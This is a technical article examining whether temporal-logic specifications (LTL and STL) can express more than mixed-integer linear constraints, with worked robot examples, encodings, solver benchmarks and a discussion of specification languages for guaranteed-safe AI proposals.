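# Do temporal-logic specifications express more than linear constraints?

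## Formulas, constraint sets and the question between them

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating requirements on how something behaves over time. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, chiefly "always", "eventually" and "until", which can express an order of events or a deadline. Examples include "stay out of the zone until you have registered" and the rule that a software agent must authenticate before it reads any data. Engineers use such formulas to check existing systems and to compute plans and controllers that meet the requirement from the start.

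Operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with scheduling and allocation, has long done a similar job with linear constraints. A planner writes linear inequalities over numerical variables, restricts some of the variables to 0 or 1, and gives the problem to a solver. Over a finite number of time steps, a temporal-logic formula can be rewritten in this form if its basic conditions are linear, and control engineers have software that does so automatically. This raises the question of what the logic adds. It may be only a notation for inequalities, it may be a notation worth having for its own sake, or it may capture some requirements that linear inequalities cannot express. The answer matters to several proposals for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, because each relies on a formal safety specification and somebody has to choose the language for it.

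### Trajectories and operators

The state of a system is a few numbers that describe it at each time step. A trajectory is the system's sequence of states x_0, x_1, ..., x_N, where N is the horizon. A predicate is a basic condition on the state at one time step, such as x_t ≤ 2. In *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants*, Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani (2026) write every predicate as α(x) ≥ 0 for some function α, so x ≤ 2 becomes 2 − x ≥ 0. If α is linear, so is the predicate.

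The operators carry a window [a,b], counted in steps from the present time t. Apart from the choice of symbols, these are the definitions that Bahari Kordabad and colleagues use:

| Operator | Written | True at time t when |
|---|---|---|
| always | G[a,b] A | A holds at every step from t+a to t+b |
| eventually | F[a,b] A | A holds at one or more steps from t+a to t+b |
| until | A U[a,b] B | B holds at some step s from t+a to t+b, and A holds at every step from t to s |

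Only "until" is basic. "Eventually A" is the special case "true until A", and "always A" means that "not A" never happens.

Authors define "until" slightly differently. In the table, A must still hold at the moment B happens, while a looser version lets A lapse at that moment. The choice can decide whether a task is possible. In one test by Bahari Kordabad and colleagues, vehicles had to stay outside a clearance zone until they registered at a charging station, and one of the three stations lay inside the zone. No vehicle can register at that station under their definition, but under the looser one a vehicle could enter the zone and register in the same step.

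The two main dialects are linear temporal logic (LTL), which works on sequences of true/false facts, and signal temporal logic (STL), introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004). STL adds time bounds to LTL's operators, and its predicates are inequalities on real-valued signals. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) makes the same distinction. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017) points out that STL is formally equivalent to LTL when time is discrete, because each inequality can be replaced with a true/false variable and each time bound with a number of steps. The paper still uses STL because it lets an engineer write deadlines in real time units and keeps the specification independent of how often the controller samples the system.

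### A robot on a line

Consider a robot that moves along a line, with position x. It must keep x ≤ 2 until it reaches a charger, which occupies the region x ≤ 0, and it has 2 steps in which to get there. Within 3 more steps it must reach x ≥ 4. In symbols:

(x ≤ 2) U[0,2] ((x ≤ 0) ∧ F[1,3](x ≥ 4))

The sign ∧ means "and". To find how much of the future a formula depends on, Raman and colleagues add up the upper time bounds of nested operators and take the largest sum. Here the horizon is 2 + 3 = 5, so six states, x_0 to x_5, determine whether the formula holds. This count can easily be off by one. Matheu, Baras and Belta (2026) consider the task "within the window [0,10], reach y ≥ 5 and hold it over [0,2]" in *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis*. They add 11 and 3 to get at most 14 time steps, but the formula depends on thirteen, y_0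 to y_12.

Four trajectories show how the robot's formula behaves:

| x_0, ..., x_5 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, 1, 3, 4 | satisfies | charger at step 2, goal at step 5 |
| 2, 3, 0, 4, 4, 4 | violates | x = 3 at step 1, before the charger |
| 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | violates | charger at step 1, so the goal is due by step 4, where x = 3 |
| 1, 0, 0, 2, 3, 4 | satisfies | charger again at step 2, so the goal may wait until step 5 |

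The last two rows differ only in that the robot waits at the charger for a step in the fourth row, so it is there at steps 1 and 2. The deadline may run from either step, and it is enough for one of them to work. Whether "until" includes the final moment makes no difference here, because x ≤ 0 implies x ≤ 2.

### Polyhedra and yes/no variables

A trajectory of the robot is a list of six numbers, or equivalently a point in six-dimensional space, so a requirement corresponds to a region of that space. "Always x ≤ 2" over the whole horizon amounts to six linear inequalities, one per step. A region defined by finitely many linear inequalities is a polyhedron. Every polyhedron is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

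No list of linear inequalities, however long, can express the condition "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1" on a single number. Both 0 and 1 satisfy the condition, but 0.5, halfway between them, does not, so the region it describes is not convex. Adding real-valued variables does not help, because projecting a polyhedron onto fewer dimensions always gives another polyhedron.

A variable z that may only be 0 or 1, a binary, does help. Suppose that x always lies between −10 and 10, and impose

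x ≤ 11z and x ≥ 1 − 11(1 − z).

With z = 0, the first inequality becomes x ≤ 0 and the second becomes x ≥ −10, which holds anyway. With z = 1, the first becomes x ≤ 11, which also holds anyway, and the second becomes x ≥ 1. The value of z determines which half of the "or" applies. If z could be 0.5, the inequalities would become x ≤ 5.5 and x ≥ −4.5, which allow x = 0.5 even though it satisfies neither half, so z must be restricted to whole numbers. Linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers are called mixed-integer linear constraints.

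The constant 11 is an instance of what practitioners call a "big M", a number large enough to switch an inequality off. *Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO* (2026) contains the general recipe, a pair of inequalities that ties z to the truth of any linear predicate:

a·x − b ≥ −M(1 − z) and a·x − b ≤ −ε + Mz.

If z = 1, then a·x ≥ b. If z = 0, then a·x ≤ b − ε. The small number ε is needed because the negation of a·x ≥ b is the strict inequality a·x < b, and solvers accept only ≤ and ≥. Values of a·x strictly between b − ε and b therefore fit neither case, so the encoding is exact only if the system never produces them.

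In *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, Kurtz and Lin (2022) encode "and" without binary variables and use them only for "or". Using fewer binary variables helps because the solver's worst-case time grows exponentially with their number. Temporal operators divide the same way. "Always" is a long "and" over time steps, "eventually" is a long "or", and "until" combines the two.

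In logic, an implicant of a formula is a set of predicates at fixed times that together are enough to make the formula true. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues work through the formula G[0,1] F[0,2] A, which means that at step 0 and again at step 1, A must hold now or within the next two steps. If A0 stands for "A holds at step 0", A1 for "A holds at step 1" and so on, the formula is equivalent to (A0 or A1 or A2) and (A1 or A2 or A3). Picking one item from each bracket gives nine combinations, but most are redundant and three implicants remain: A1 alone, A2 alone, and A0 together with A3. If A is linear, each implicant is a set of linear inequalities that defines a polyhedron, so the trajectories that satisfy the formula form a union of three polyhedra.

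The robot's formula also needs its binary variables. The trajectory 0, 4, 2, 2, 2, 2 satisfies it, with the charger at step 0 and the goal at step 1. So does 2, 2, 0, 2, 2, 4. Their average, 1, 3, 1, 2, 2, 3, does not, because the robot never reaches the charger. The set of satisfying trajectories is therefore not convex, and linear inequalities alone cannot define it.

### Guaranteed-safe AI and its specification languages

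*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, either outright or with a bound on the probability of failure. The certificate is easier to check than to find. The paper notes that without a world model, one can verify only relations between a system's inputs and outputs, whereas harm happens in the world. It uses "safety" broadly, for the most important requirements of correct behaviour. The term has a narrower meaning in formal methods, where a safety property is one whose every violation shows up after finitely many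 steps.

They suggest writing the specification in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a temporal logic whose formulas can bound probabilities, as in "with probability at least 0.99, the robot registers before it enters the zone". They also suggest a conjunction of linear inequalities on reachability probabilities, the chances that the system ever gets into given sets of states. They give both options as examples in a single sentence and do not compare them. They favour richer languages because they hold that probabilistic temporal logics can state properties that reward functions, the usual way to formalise goals in machine learning, typically cannot. This leaves open whether the logic can also express more than linear constraints. Their self-driving car example allows a wider range of specifications, with a "rulebook" that may mix cost functions, temporal-logic properties, probability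 bounds and automata.

Of the attempts to build such a system that the authors have been involved in, the best funded is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose documents have shifted in emphasis. The original programme thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), defined specifications as predicates about counterfactual probabilities over trajectories. Its sample specification puts a limit of one in ten thousand on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. This is a single inequality on a probability, and anything temporal is part of the definition of "harmed". The April 2024 call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), was more exact. It said the programme's language could support certificates for statements that combine linear inequalities using "and" and "or", where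 the inequalities compare the probabilities of predicates at different times. Such statements again describe a union of polyhedra, but in a space of probabilities rather than positions. The call then added, as an option, that the language "may support a richer probabilistic temporal logic".

By May 2026, the programme's new thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, described specifications as "probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries" and no longer mentioned linear inequalities in that passage. Her stated reasons for revising the programme concern the pace of AI progress and the fading prospect of international agreement, not specification languages. The same revision moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models into tooling, which includes the specification language, so more money now depends on the choice of language.

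Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, report that temporal logic dominates the specification literature on agents built on large language models. They also define a safety property as a temporal-logic formula from the outset. But the logic's popularity is weak evidence that it can do something constraints cannot. Researchers might use it only because model checkers, the standard verification tools, take it as input.

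### Two meanings of "express"

Whether temporal logic expresses more than linear constraints depends on which of two easily confused meanings of "express" we use.

For a fixed horizon, say 5, the robot's formula defines a set of six-state trajectories. A mixed-integer constraint set also defines a set of trajectories, those for which some choice of the binaries satisfies every inequality. In this first sense, the two express the same thing exactly when these sets are equal, no matter how long or clear the formula or the constraints are.

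If the horizon is open and the deadlines are dropped, the robot must only keep x ≤ 2 until it reaches x ≤ 0. The formula is the same whether the run lasts 5 steps or 5,000. A constraint set has separate variables for each step, so the set written for horizon 5 contains no x_6. Covering every horizon requires a constraint template, a rule that generates a constraint set for each N. Optimisation modelling languages have offered this for decades. The modeller writes "x[t] ≤ 2 for t in 0..N" once and the software fills in the rest. In this second sense, expressing a requirement means describing the right set of trajectories at every horizon with one finite text, so it is fairer to compare a formula with a template than with a single constraint set.

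Open horizons are common in practice. Dantas and colleagues treat an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions, but plans differ in length from task to task, so a rule such as "authenticate before reading data" has to work for all of them. Raman and colleagues prefer specifications that do not depend on the sampling interval for the same reason. If an engineer halves the interval, a two-hour deadline covers twice as many steps, so the constraint set has to change, but the formula, written in hours, does not. A template with the interval as a parameter would also work. Requirements on runs that never end, such as "p happens again and again", go beyond open horizons, and no finite horizon captures them.

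### What the logic might add

Both STL and constraints can grade a trajectory as well as pass or fail it. On 1, 0, −1, 1, 3, 5 the robot's STL formula holds with a margin, or "robustness", of 1, so it would still be true if each position shifted by up to one unit in either direction. Kurtz and Lin include this margin in their constraints as an ordinary continuous variable, which the solver maximises.

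Five possible gains remain. Expressiveness, in either sense of the word, is a matter for proof, which requires finding a requirement that one notation can state and the other cannot. The comparison could favour either notation. Brevity is the length of the shortest adequate description, which can differ enormously between notations of equal power. ARIA's call prioritised short descriptions over reducing computation. Compositionality is how easily one can join two specifications, or change one part, without reworking the others.

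Measuring readability requires experiments on people, because a formula is readable if its readers can correctly tell which trajectories satisfy it. Engineers' impressions are mixed. Raman and colleagues list readability among the advantages of STL. Matheu and colleagues warn that STL plans quickly become intractable when they involve long horizons and fallback behaviour, and they turn to behaviour trees, a graphical notation that robot designers use, for help. Finally, auditability concerns the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct before a guarantee can be relied on. The specification is part of that base whether it is written as formulas or as constraints. A translator from formulas to constraints may also be part of it, in which case using the logic could give the auditor more to check even where it shortens the specification.

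## How a finite-horizon formula becomes linear constraints

To turn a formula into constraints, the translator writes it out over time, moves every "not" down to the predicates, gives each part of the formula a variable, and then relates the variables with linear inequalities. The robot's formula from above, (x ≤ 2) U[0,2] ((x ≤ 0) ∧ F[1,3](x ≥ 4)), is short enough to translate by hand.

### Writing the formula out over time

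At a fixed horizon, as noted above, "always" is a long "and" over time steps and "eventually" a long "or". "A until B" is an "or" over the steps at which B might happen, and each option says that B holds at that step and A holds at every step up to it. For nested operators the same rules apply again to the inner formula, read at the later step. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues call this unrolling. What remains is a formula of ordinary logic about inequalities at fixed steps. For the robot it reads:

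- x_0 ≤ 0, and (x_1 ≥ 4 or x_2 ≥ 4 or x_3 ≥ 4); or
- x_0 ≤ 2 and x_1 ≤ 0, and (x_2 ≥ 4 or x_3 ≥ 4 or x_4 ≥ 4); or
- x_0 ≤ 2 and x_1 ≤ 2 and x_2 ≤ 0, and (x_3 ≥ 4 or x_4 ≥ 4 or x_5 ≥ 4).

Each line fixes the step at which the robot reaches the charger. It omits the condition x ≤ 2 at that step because x ≤ 0 implies it.

The robot's formula contains no "not". When a formula does contain one, the translator pushes it inwards with De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (A and B)" into "not A, or not B", and "not (A or B)" into "not A, and not B". Bahari Kordabad and colleagues work through the negation of A U[1,2] B, which has four minimal ways to fail: A is false at step 0, or A is false at step 1, or B is false at both steps 1 and 2, or B is false at step 1 and A is false at step 2. So a negated "until" is again a combination of "and" and "or", and the only negations left apply directly to predicates.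 The negation of x ≤ 2 is the strict inequality x > 2, which the translator replaces with x ≥ 2 + δ for a small margin δ.

### One variable for each part of the formula

Raman and colleagues published this kind of encoding for STL in 2014 and extended it in 2017. Before that, a group working on aircraft electrical loads had turned similar requirements into mixed-integer constraints by hand, which Raman and colleagues found "cumbersome and problem-specific". Mixed-integer encodings of LTL already existed, and Raman and colleagues acknowledge in the 2017 paper that one could convert the STL formula to LTL and use one of those to get only a yes/no answer. Their work added automatic translation for STL and constraints that compute the margin.

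In the yes/no version each predicate at each step gets a binary, tied to the predicate by the pair of big-M inequalities given above. Write p_t for "x_t ≤ 2", c_t for "x_t ≤ 0" (charger) and g_t for "x_t ≥ 4" (goal). If x stays between −10 and 10, the pair for c_t is

x_t ≤ 10(1 − c_t) and x_t ≥ ε − (10 + ε)c_t.

Each larger part of the formula then gets a variable z of its own, computed from the variables z_1, ..., z_n of its parts. Kurtz and Lin (2021), in *A More Scalable Mixed-Integer Encoding for Metric Temporal Logic*, give the inequalities in their cleanest form:

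| z stands for | Linear constraints |
|---|---|
| z_1 and ... and z_n | z ≤ z_i for every i, and z ≥ z_1 + ... + z_n − (n − 1) |
| z_1 or ... or z_n | z ≥ z_i for every i, and z ≤ z_1 + ... + z_n |
| not z_1 | z = 1 − z_1 |

If every z_i is 0 or 1, these constraints force z to the correct value, which is also 0 or 1. The variable z can therefore be continuous between 0 and 1, and only the predicates need binary variables. "Until" needs no new rule, because unrolling has already turned it into an "or" of "and"s.

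For the robot, let f_s mean "the goal comes within 3 steps after step s", so f_0 is the "or" of g_1, g_2 and g_3. Let w_s mean "the charger visit at step s satisfies the formula", which is the "and" of c_s, f_s and p_0 to p_s. The whole formula is the "or" of w_0, w_1 and w_2, and a last constraint sets its variable to 1. This takes 11 binary variables (three p, three c, five g) and 7 continuous ones. The trajectory 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 fails because it reaches the goal too late. The robot is at the charger at step 1, but g_5 is the only goal variable equal to 1, so f_1 = 0 and therefore w_1 = 0. The robot is not at the charger at steps 0 and 2, so w_0 = w_2 = 0. The variable for the whole formula is then at most w_0 + w_1 + w_2 = 0, so it cannot equal 1 and the trajectory is infeasible.

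In general, Raman and colleagues' encoding uses binary variables in proportion to the horizon times the number of predicates, and continuous variables in proportion to the horizon times the number of operators. Their other encoding gives each part of the formula a margin instead of a truth value. "And" becomes a minimum and "or" a maximum, and extra binaries select the smallest or largest argument. In tests over 30 steps, this encoding produced three to five times as many constraints, but creating and solving the problem took no more than about twice as long, except for one nested formula.

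### Binaries only where there is a choice

A formula built only from predicates, "and" and "always" leaves no choice about which predicates must hold or when. Raman and colleagues prove that such a formula adds only convex constraints, so with linear predicates and linear dynamics the planning problem is an ordinary linear program, solvable in polynomial time. A translator that attaches a binary variable to every predicate still does so for this formula, even though the variables are unnecessary.

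The 2022 encoding by Kurtz and Lin uses binary variables only for "or". It first pushes the negations down to the predicates. After that, making one part of the formula true can never make the whole formula false, so the constraints need to work in only one direction: if a part's variable z is 1, the part must hold, and if z is 0, nothing follows. Flipping z therefore does not negate the part. An "and" needs only z ≤ z_i for every i. For an "or" with n options, the solver has to select exactly one option, or none if the "or" itself is switched off. Kurtz and Lin number these n + 1 possibilities in binary and use one binary variable for each digit. With three options there are four possibilities, 00, 01, 10 and 11, so two binary variables are enough. If they take the values 1 and 0, linear constraints force the variables for 00, 01 and 11 to zero, which leaves only 10.

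The robot's formula has four "or"s with three options each, so this encoding uses 8 binaries, compared with 11 for the older one. A modeller working by hand can use only four, two to choose the charger step and two to choose the delay, because only the charger visit that the solver selects needs a goal. The constraint for charger step s and delay d is x_{s+d} ≥ 4 − 14(2 − λ_s − μ_d), where λ_s and μ_d are 1 for the selected step and delay and 0 otherwise.

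The saving grows with the horizon. In one of Kurtz and Lin's benchmarks, a robot must avoid an obstacle, stay in one of two regions for a while and reach a goal. Over 50 steps, their encoding needed 166 binaries compared with 2,616 for the standard one, and the solver took 13.3 seconds instead of 749. In another task, with five groups of targets over 25 steps, their encoding used fewer than half as many binaries as the standard one, but the solver took 16.8 seconds instead of 3.36.

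The number of binaries is thus a poor guide to speed. A solver fixes some binaries, lets the others take any value between 0 and 1, and solves the resulting easy problem, called the relaxation. If the relaxation has no solution, or its best cost is worse than that of a plan already found, the solver discards every combination that begins with those fixed values. A tight relaxation, one that admits few false solutions, lets the solver discard more combinations. In a 2021 paper, Kurtz and Lin deliberately tightened the relaxation for a robot on a grid by using a binary for every possible move instead of one for every cell, even though this required more binaries. The time to find an optimal route past six kinds of waypoint fell from 1 hour 25 minutes to 26 seconds. The temporal-logic specification was the same in both runs. A user who writes the specification as a formula can therefore switch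 encodings without changing it, while one who writes the constraints directly has to rewrite and recheck them.

### The implicant theorem

The encodings show that constraints can reproduce a formula, and a 2026 theorem by Bahari Kordabad and colleagues describes the shape of the resulting set. The theorem builds the implicants introduced above from the unrolled formula. A single predicate has one implicant, itself. The implicants of "H or K" are those of H together with those of K. The implicants of "H and K" come from merging each implicant of H with each implicant of K.

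The theorem says that the margin of a finite-horizon STL formula on a trajectory equals

max over implicants C of ( min over predicates c in C of the margin of c ).

A trajectory therefore satisfies the formula with margin at least δ exactly when all the predicates in at least one implicant hold with margin at least δ.

The proof follows the translation and checks that each step leaves the margin alone. Unrolling does, because STL defines the margin of "always" as a minimum over time steps and that of "eventually" as a maximum, just as for "and" and "or". Pushing a negation inwards does, because −min(a, b) = max(−a, −b). The last step collects the choices, and it works because a minimum of maxima is a maximum of minima:

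min(max_i a_i, max_j b_j) = max over all pairs (i, j) of min(a_i, b_j).

On the left, we choose the best option for each bracket separately. On the right, we choose the best pair of options, one for each bracket, and this pair consists of the same two options. Applying this identity from the innermost brackets outwards gives the theorem.

The trajectory 1, 0, −1, 1, 3, 5 has margin 1, as given above, because of the implicant "charger at step 2, goal at step 5". The margins of x_0 ≤ 2, x_1 ≤ 2, x_2 ≤ 2, x_2 ≤ 0 and x_5 ≥ 4 are 1, 2, 3, 1 and 1, with minimum 1. All the other implicants have a negative minimum. The highest is −1, for "charger at step 1, goal at step 4" and "charger at step 2, goal at step 4", because x_4 = 3 is 1 below the goal threshold of 4.

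Any formula built from "and" and "or" can be expanded, by a familiar rule of logic, into a list of alternatives, each a plain "and". The new result is that this expansion preserves the margins exactly, for any nesting of operators. If the predicates are linear, each alternative is a finite list of linear inequalities, which defines a polyhedron, so the trajectories that satisfy the formula with margin δ form a finite union of polyhedra. At a fixed horizon and up to the margin, mixed-integer linear constraints can therefore describe any set of trajectories that STL with linear predicates can, provided the variables are bounded.

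For the robot there are nine polyhedra. Each consists of the conditions at the start of a row and the inequality in one cell:

| Charger visit | Goal 1 step later | Goal 2 steps later | Goal 3 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 0: x_0 ≤ 0 | x_1 ≥ 4 | x_2 ≥ 4 | x_3 ≥ 4 |
| step 1: x_0 ≤ 2, x_1 ≤ 0 | x_2 ≥ 4 | x_3 ≥ 4 | x_4 ≥ 4 |
| step 2: x_0 ≤ 2, x_1 ≤ 2, x_2 ≤ 0 | x_3 ≥ 4 | x_4 ≥ 4 | x_5 ≥ 4 |

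The polyhedra overlap. For example, the trajectory 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 lies in six of them. All of them are needed, though, because each contains a trajectory that lies in no other. The trajectory 2, 2, 0, 4, 1, 1, for instance, lies only in the one at the bottom left. The robot's dynamics may rule some out. If the robot can move at most 2 units per step, it cannot get from x ≤ 0 to x ≥ 4 in one step, so the polyhedra in the first column are empty and six remain.

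### Why nobody writes out the list

With nine polyhedra, one could solve nine linear programs without any binaries and keep the best answer, but the number of polyhedra can grow exponentially. For example, G[0,9] F[0,2] A requires that at each of ten steps, A holds at that step or within the next two. Unrolled, this is an "and" of ten brackets with three options each, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 raw selections. Using one binary per option in each bracket takes 30 binaries, and Kurtz and Lin's numbering uses 20. The older encoding, with one binary per predicate per step, needs only 12 because the brackets share predicates.

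In this example, not all 59,049 selections are needed. Neighbouring brackets overlap, so a single A can satisfy up to three of them, and only 46 implicants remain once the redundant selections are removed. That number still grows by a factor of about 1.4 with each further step. For a hundred successive steps it is around 700 trillion, while using one binary variable per step requires 102 variables. If the ten windows do not overlap, as in "reach A once in every block of three steps", all 59,049 selections are needed.

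A solver that works with binary variables also faces an exponential number of combinations in the worst case, but it can discard many of them at once. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues instead avoid the full list by producing the implicants one at a time, most promising first. Their method begins by solving one approximate problem in which smooth functions replace "min" and "max". It scores each implicant by the smallest margin among its predicates along the resulting trajectory, which need not satisfy the formula. The method then takes the implicants in order of score, imposes each one's predicates in turn as ordinary constraints, and stops at the first plan that satisfies the formula. A bad ranking slows the search but never eliminates an implicant, so the method finds a plan whenever one exists, as long as the underlying solver does so for each implicant.

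They compared this with SCIP, a general mixed-integer solver, on the charging-station task with 3 to 8 vehicles. After registering, each vehicle had to reach one of the goals within 12 steps while avoiding an obstacle and the other vehicles throughout. The vehicles steer like unicycles and the regions are discs, so neither the dynamics nor the predicates are linear. The encoding given to SCIP used binary variables only for the "or"s. They ran SCIP with ten random seeds, stopping each run at the first satisfying plan or after 10,000 seconds.

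| Vehicles | Ranked implicants: time (s) | SCIP: runs that succeeded | SCIP: mean time of those runs (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 10 of 10 | 132 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 10 of 10 | 563 |
| 5 | 64.6 | 9 of 10 | 1,301 |
| 6 | 42.2 | 3 of 10 | 2,098 |
| 7 | 75.8 | 2 of 10 | 6,492 |
| 8 | 134.5 | 1 of 10 | 5,046 |

In the largest case, each of the eight vehicles can choose among 7 registration steps, 3 stations, 12 arrival delays and 8 goals. That makes 2,016 combinations per vehicle and more than 10^26 for all eight together. When the team shifted the starts and goals at random ten times, the search never needed more than six implicants, although the first was infeasible in five of the ten trials.

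The result is weak evidence about the linear case, because mixed-integer solvers depend on fast linear relaxations, which are unavailable with nonlinear dynamics. The ranked method also benefited from skipping geometrically impossible implicants, such as those using a station inside the clearance zone, and from trying those in which two vehicles share a goal last. It stops at the first plan it finds, so another implicant might give a plan with a lower objective value. In this experiment, its plans had lower objective values than SCIP's first ones.

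### Weights in place of binaries

Another line of work removes the binaries by rewriting the "or". Han, Verhagen and Tumova (2025), in *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use the fact that the largest of several numbers is at least δ exactly when some weighted average of them is at least δ, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. This holds because a weighted average can never exceed the largest number, and it equals that number if all the weight is there. Each "or" therefore gets one continuous weight per option instead of binaries. The feasible trajectories stay exactly the same, and the number of extra variables grows only in proportion to the size of the unrolled formula.

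For the condition "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1" the constraint becomes

λ(−x) + (1 − λ)(x − 1) ≥ 0, with λ between 0 and 1.

A binary value of 0.5 allowed x = 0.5, but with a weight λ of 0.5 no x satisfies the constraint, because the left side is −0.5 whatever x is. However, λ multiplies x, so the constraint is no longer linear. The pairs (x, λ) that satisfy it form two separate pieces, one with λ above 0.5 and x ≤ 0, the other with λ below 0.5 and x ≥ 1, so the choice is still discrete even without a binary. A solver that improves its current guess by small steps has to cross an infeasible gap to get from one piece to the other.

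In Han and colleagues' tests on four benchmark tasks from Kurtz and Lin, the mixed-integer solver exceeded its 600-second limit on every task at 75 steps, while the weight-based method produced a plan for three of the four. On one task at 50 steps, the weight-based method took 5 seconds and the mixed-integer solver took 470, with nearly identical costs (1.68 and 1.67). The weight-based runs, however, started from stretched versions of optimal 25-step plans that the mixed-integer solver had found. On a nonlinear task with random starting guesses, 19 of 100 runs found no plan. The paper proves that the reformulated problem has the same optimal value as the original, but states that a solver is not guaranteed to find it.

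Bahari Kordabad and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a one-dimensional example. A controller picks a number u between −1 and 1 that must lie in one of two target intervals, [−1.5, −0.5] or [1.5, 2.5], the second of which is out of reach. For u above 0.5, the unreachable target is nearer. A local solver that starts there tends to shift the weight to that target, move u to 1 and get stuck, although u = −0.5 is valid. Starting with the weight on the correct target does not help if u starts at 0.9, because the solver can move the weight. In the task with three vehicles, the weights failed in the same way from both starting points the team tried.

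Wehbeh and Kerrigan published a related reformulation in January 2026. It rewrites any logical constraint as an "and" of "or"s, then treats it as a max-min problem. Han and colleagues had considered the and-of-ors form but avoided it because it makes the formula longer. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) adopts the weights of Han and colleagues for systems subject to random disturbances, on the grounds that mixed-integer forms scale badly with nonlinear dynamics and long horizons. The weights are useful for such systems, but they do not make the requirement any more linear.

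### What the translation assumes

The predicates must be linear in the state. A disc-shaped zone therefore has to be replaced by a polygon. Staying outside a polygon is an "or" over its edges, so a closer approximation of the disc, which has more edges, needs more binary variables. The predicates need not be linear in other quantities. Sessa, Frick and colleagues (2018), in *From Uncertainty Data to Robust Policies for Temporal Logic Planning*, plan around rectangular obstacles whose position and angle are uncertain. The angle enters through sines and cosines, but for any given angle the predicate is linear in the vehicle's position, so the standard encoding applies.

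The variables must be bounded, because M has to be at least as large as the greatest possible violation. Sessa and colleagues calculate their constants from the largest and smallest differences between the two sides of each inequality over the permitted states, and these are finite only because the set of permitted states is bounded. M should also be reasonably tight. If the modeller sets M = 1,000 for a robot that never leaves [−10, 10], the encoding remains correct, but relaxing the binary to 0.5 permits almost anything, so the relaxation doesn't help the solver.

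Strict inequalities need a margin. With δ = 0.02, the value Bahari Kordabad and colleagues use, the constraint for "not (x ≤ 2)" rejects x = 2.01, even though that value satisfies the formula. The constraint never accepts a value that violates the formula. For a formula without negated predicates, like the robot's, the margin can be zero, and the constraints then match the formula exactly.

The last assumption is that time passes in steps, and it is the one most likely to matter in practice.

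### Between the samples

STL was defined for signals in continuous time, whereas the constraints apply only to the sampled states x_0, x_1, x_2 and so on. Suppose a robot must never enter the zone between x = 1 and x = 1.5. If it is at 0.8 at one step and at 1.7 at the next, it satisfies every constraint even though it has driven through the zone. Conversely, a robot that must eventually reach a charger, but touches it only between two steps, satisfies the formula and violates the constraints. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, explain that sampled "always" constraints can miss violations and sampled "eventually" constraints can be needlessly restrictive. Since "until" contains both operators, a sampled "until" can have either problem. Raman and colleagues leave the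 relation between continuous and sampled time outside their paper's scope.

Halving the time step narrows the gap but roughly doubles the number of binaries in an encoding that has one for each predicate and step. Two groups instead kept the mixed-integer form and changed what the variables represent. *Time-Robust Path Planning with Piece-Wise Linear Trajectory for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Le, Noorani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trajectory as a few waypoints joined by straight lines, and makes the time of each waypoint a variable. A binary then indicates that a whole segment lies inside a region, which holds if both its ends do, because the region is convex. For a segment to count as outside, both ends must lie beyond the same edge of the polygon. This covers every instant along the planned path, and the size of the problem depends on the number of waypoints, not on the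 length of the horizon. The encoding misses some valid plans, because a segment can pass a corner without touching the region while its ends lie beyond different edges.

Sato, An and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications*, use continuous time to generate example trajectories that show engineers what a formula from a driving-safety standard permits. They divide time into intervals whose end points the solver chooses, and give every part of the formula one truth value per interval. Solvers do not accept strict inequalities, so neighbouring intervals have to share an end point, where a formula may be changing from true to false. They therefore require only that, on each interval, a part of the formula is either true throughout or at no point true with margin δ. The user sets the number of intervals in advance, so if the solver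 finds no trajectory, this rules out only those whose truth values change few enough times to fit.

Other methods do not rely on linear constraints. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction* (2024) adds a variable to the system that accumulates any violation of a constraint, and requires it to end at its starting value. Since the variable can never decrease, the constraint must have held at almost every instant. This handles "always". Uzun and Açıkmeşe extend the idea to "eventually" and "until" by measuring how much each condition is violated, with zero for those that hold. All the conditions hold if the sum of the squared violations is zero, and at least one holds if their product is zero. In continuous time, the sum becomes an integral and the product becomes the exponential of an integral of logarithms, and each can be an extra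 variable of the system. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so they add a small constant inside the logarithm, which makes the result approximate. For a critical "always" requirement such as avoiding an obstacle, they recommend a small buffer around the obstacle to make up for the error.

*Sampling-Based Planning Under STL Specifications* (2025) turns a formula into a region that changes over time and plans trajectories that stay inside it. To show that a suitable control input always exists, the method splits time into intervals on which this condition is a set of linear inequalities. By convexity, checking the corners of each piece also covers its interior. Uzun and Açıkmeşe say the method applies to only a fragment of STL.

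## What linear constraints describe that temporal logic cannot

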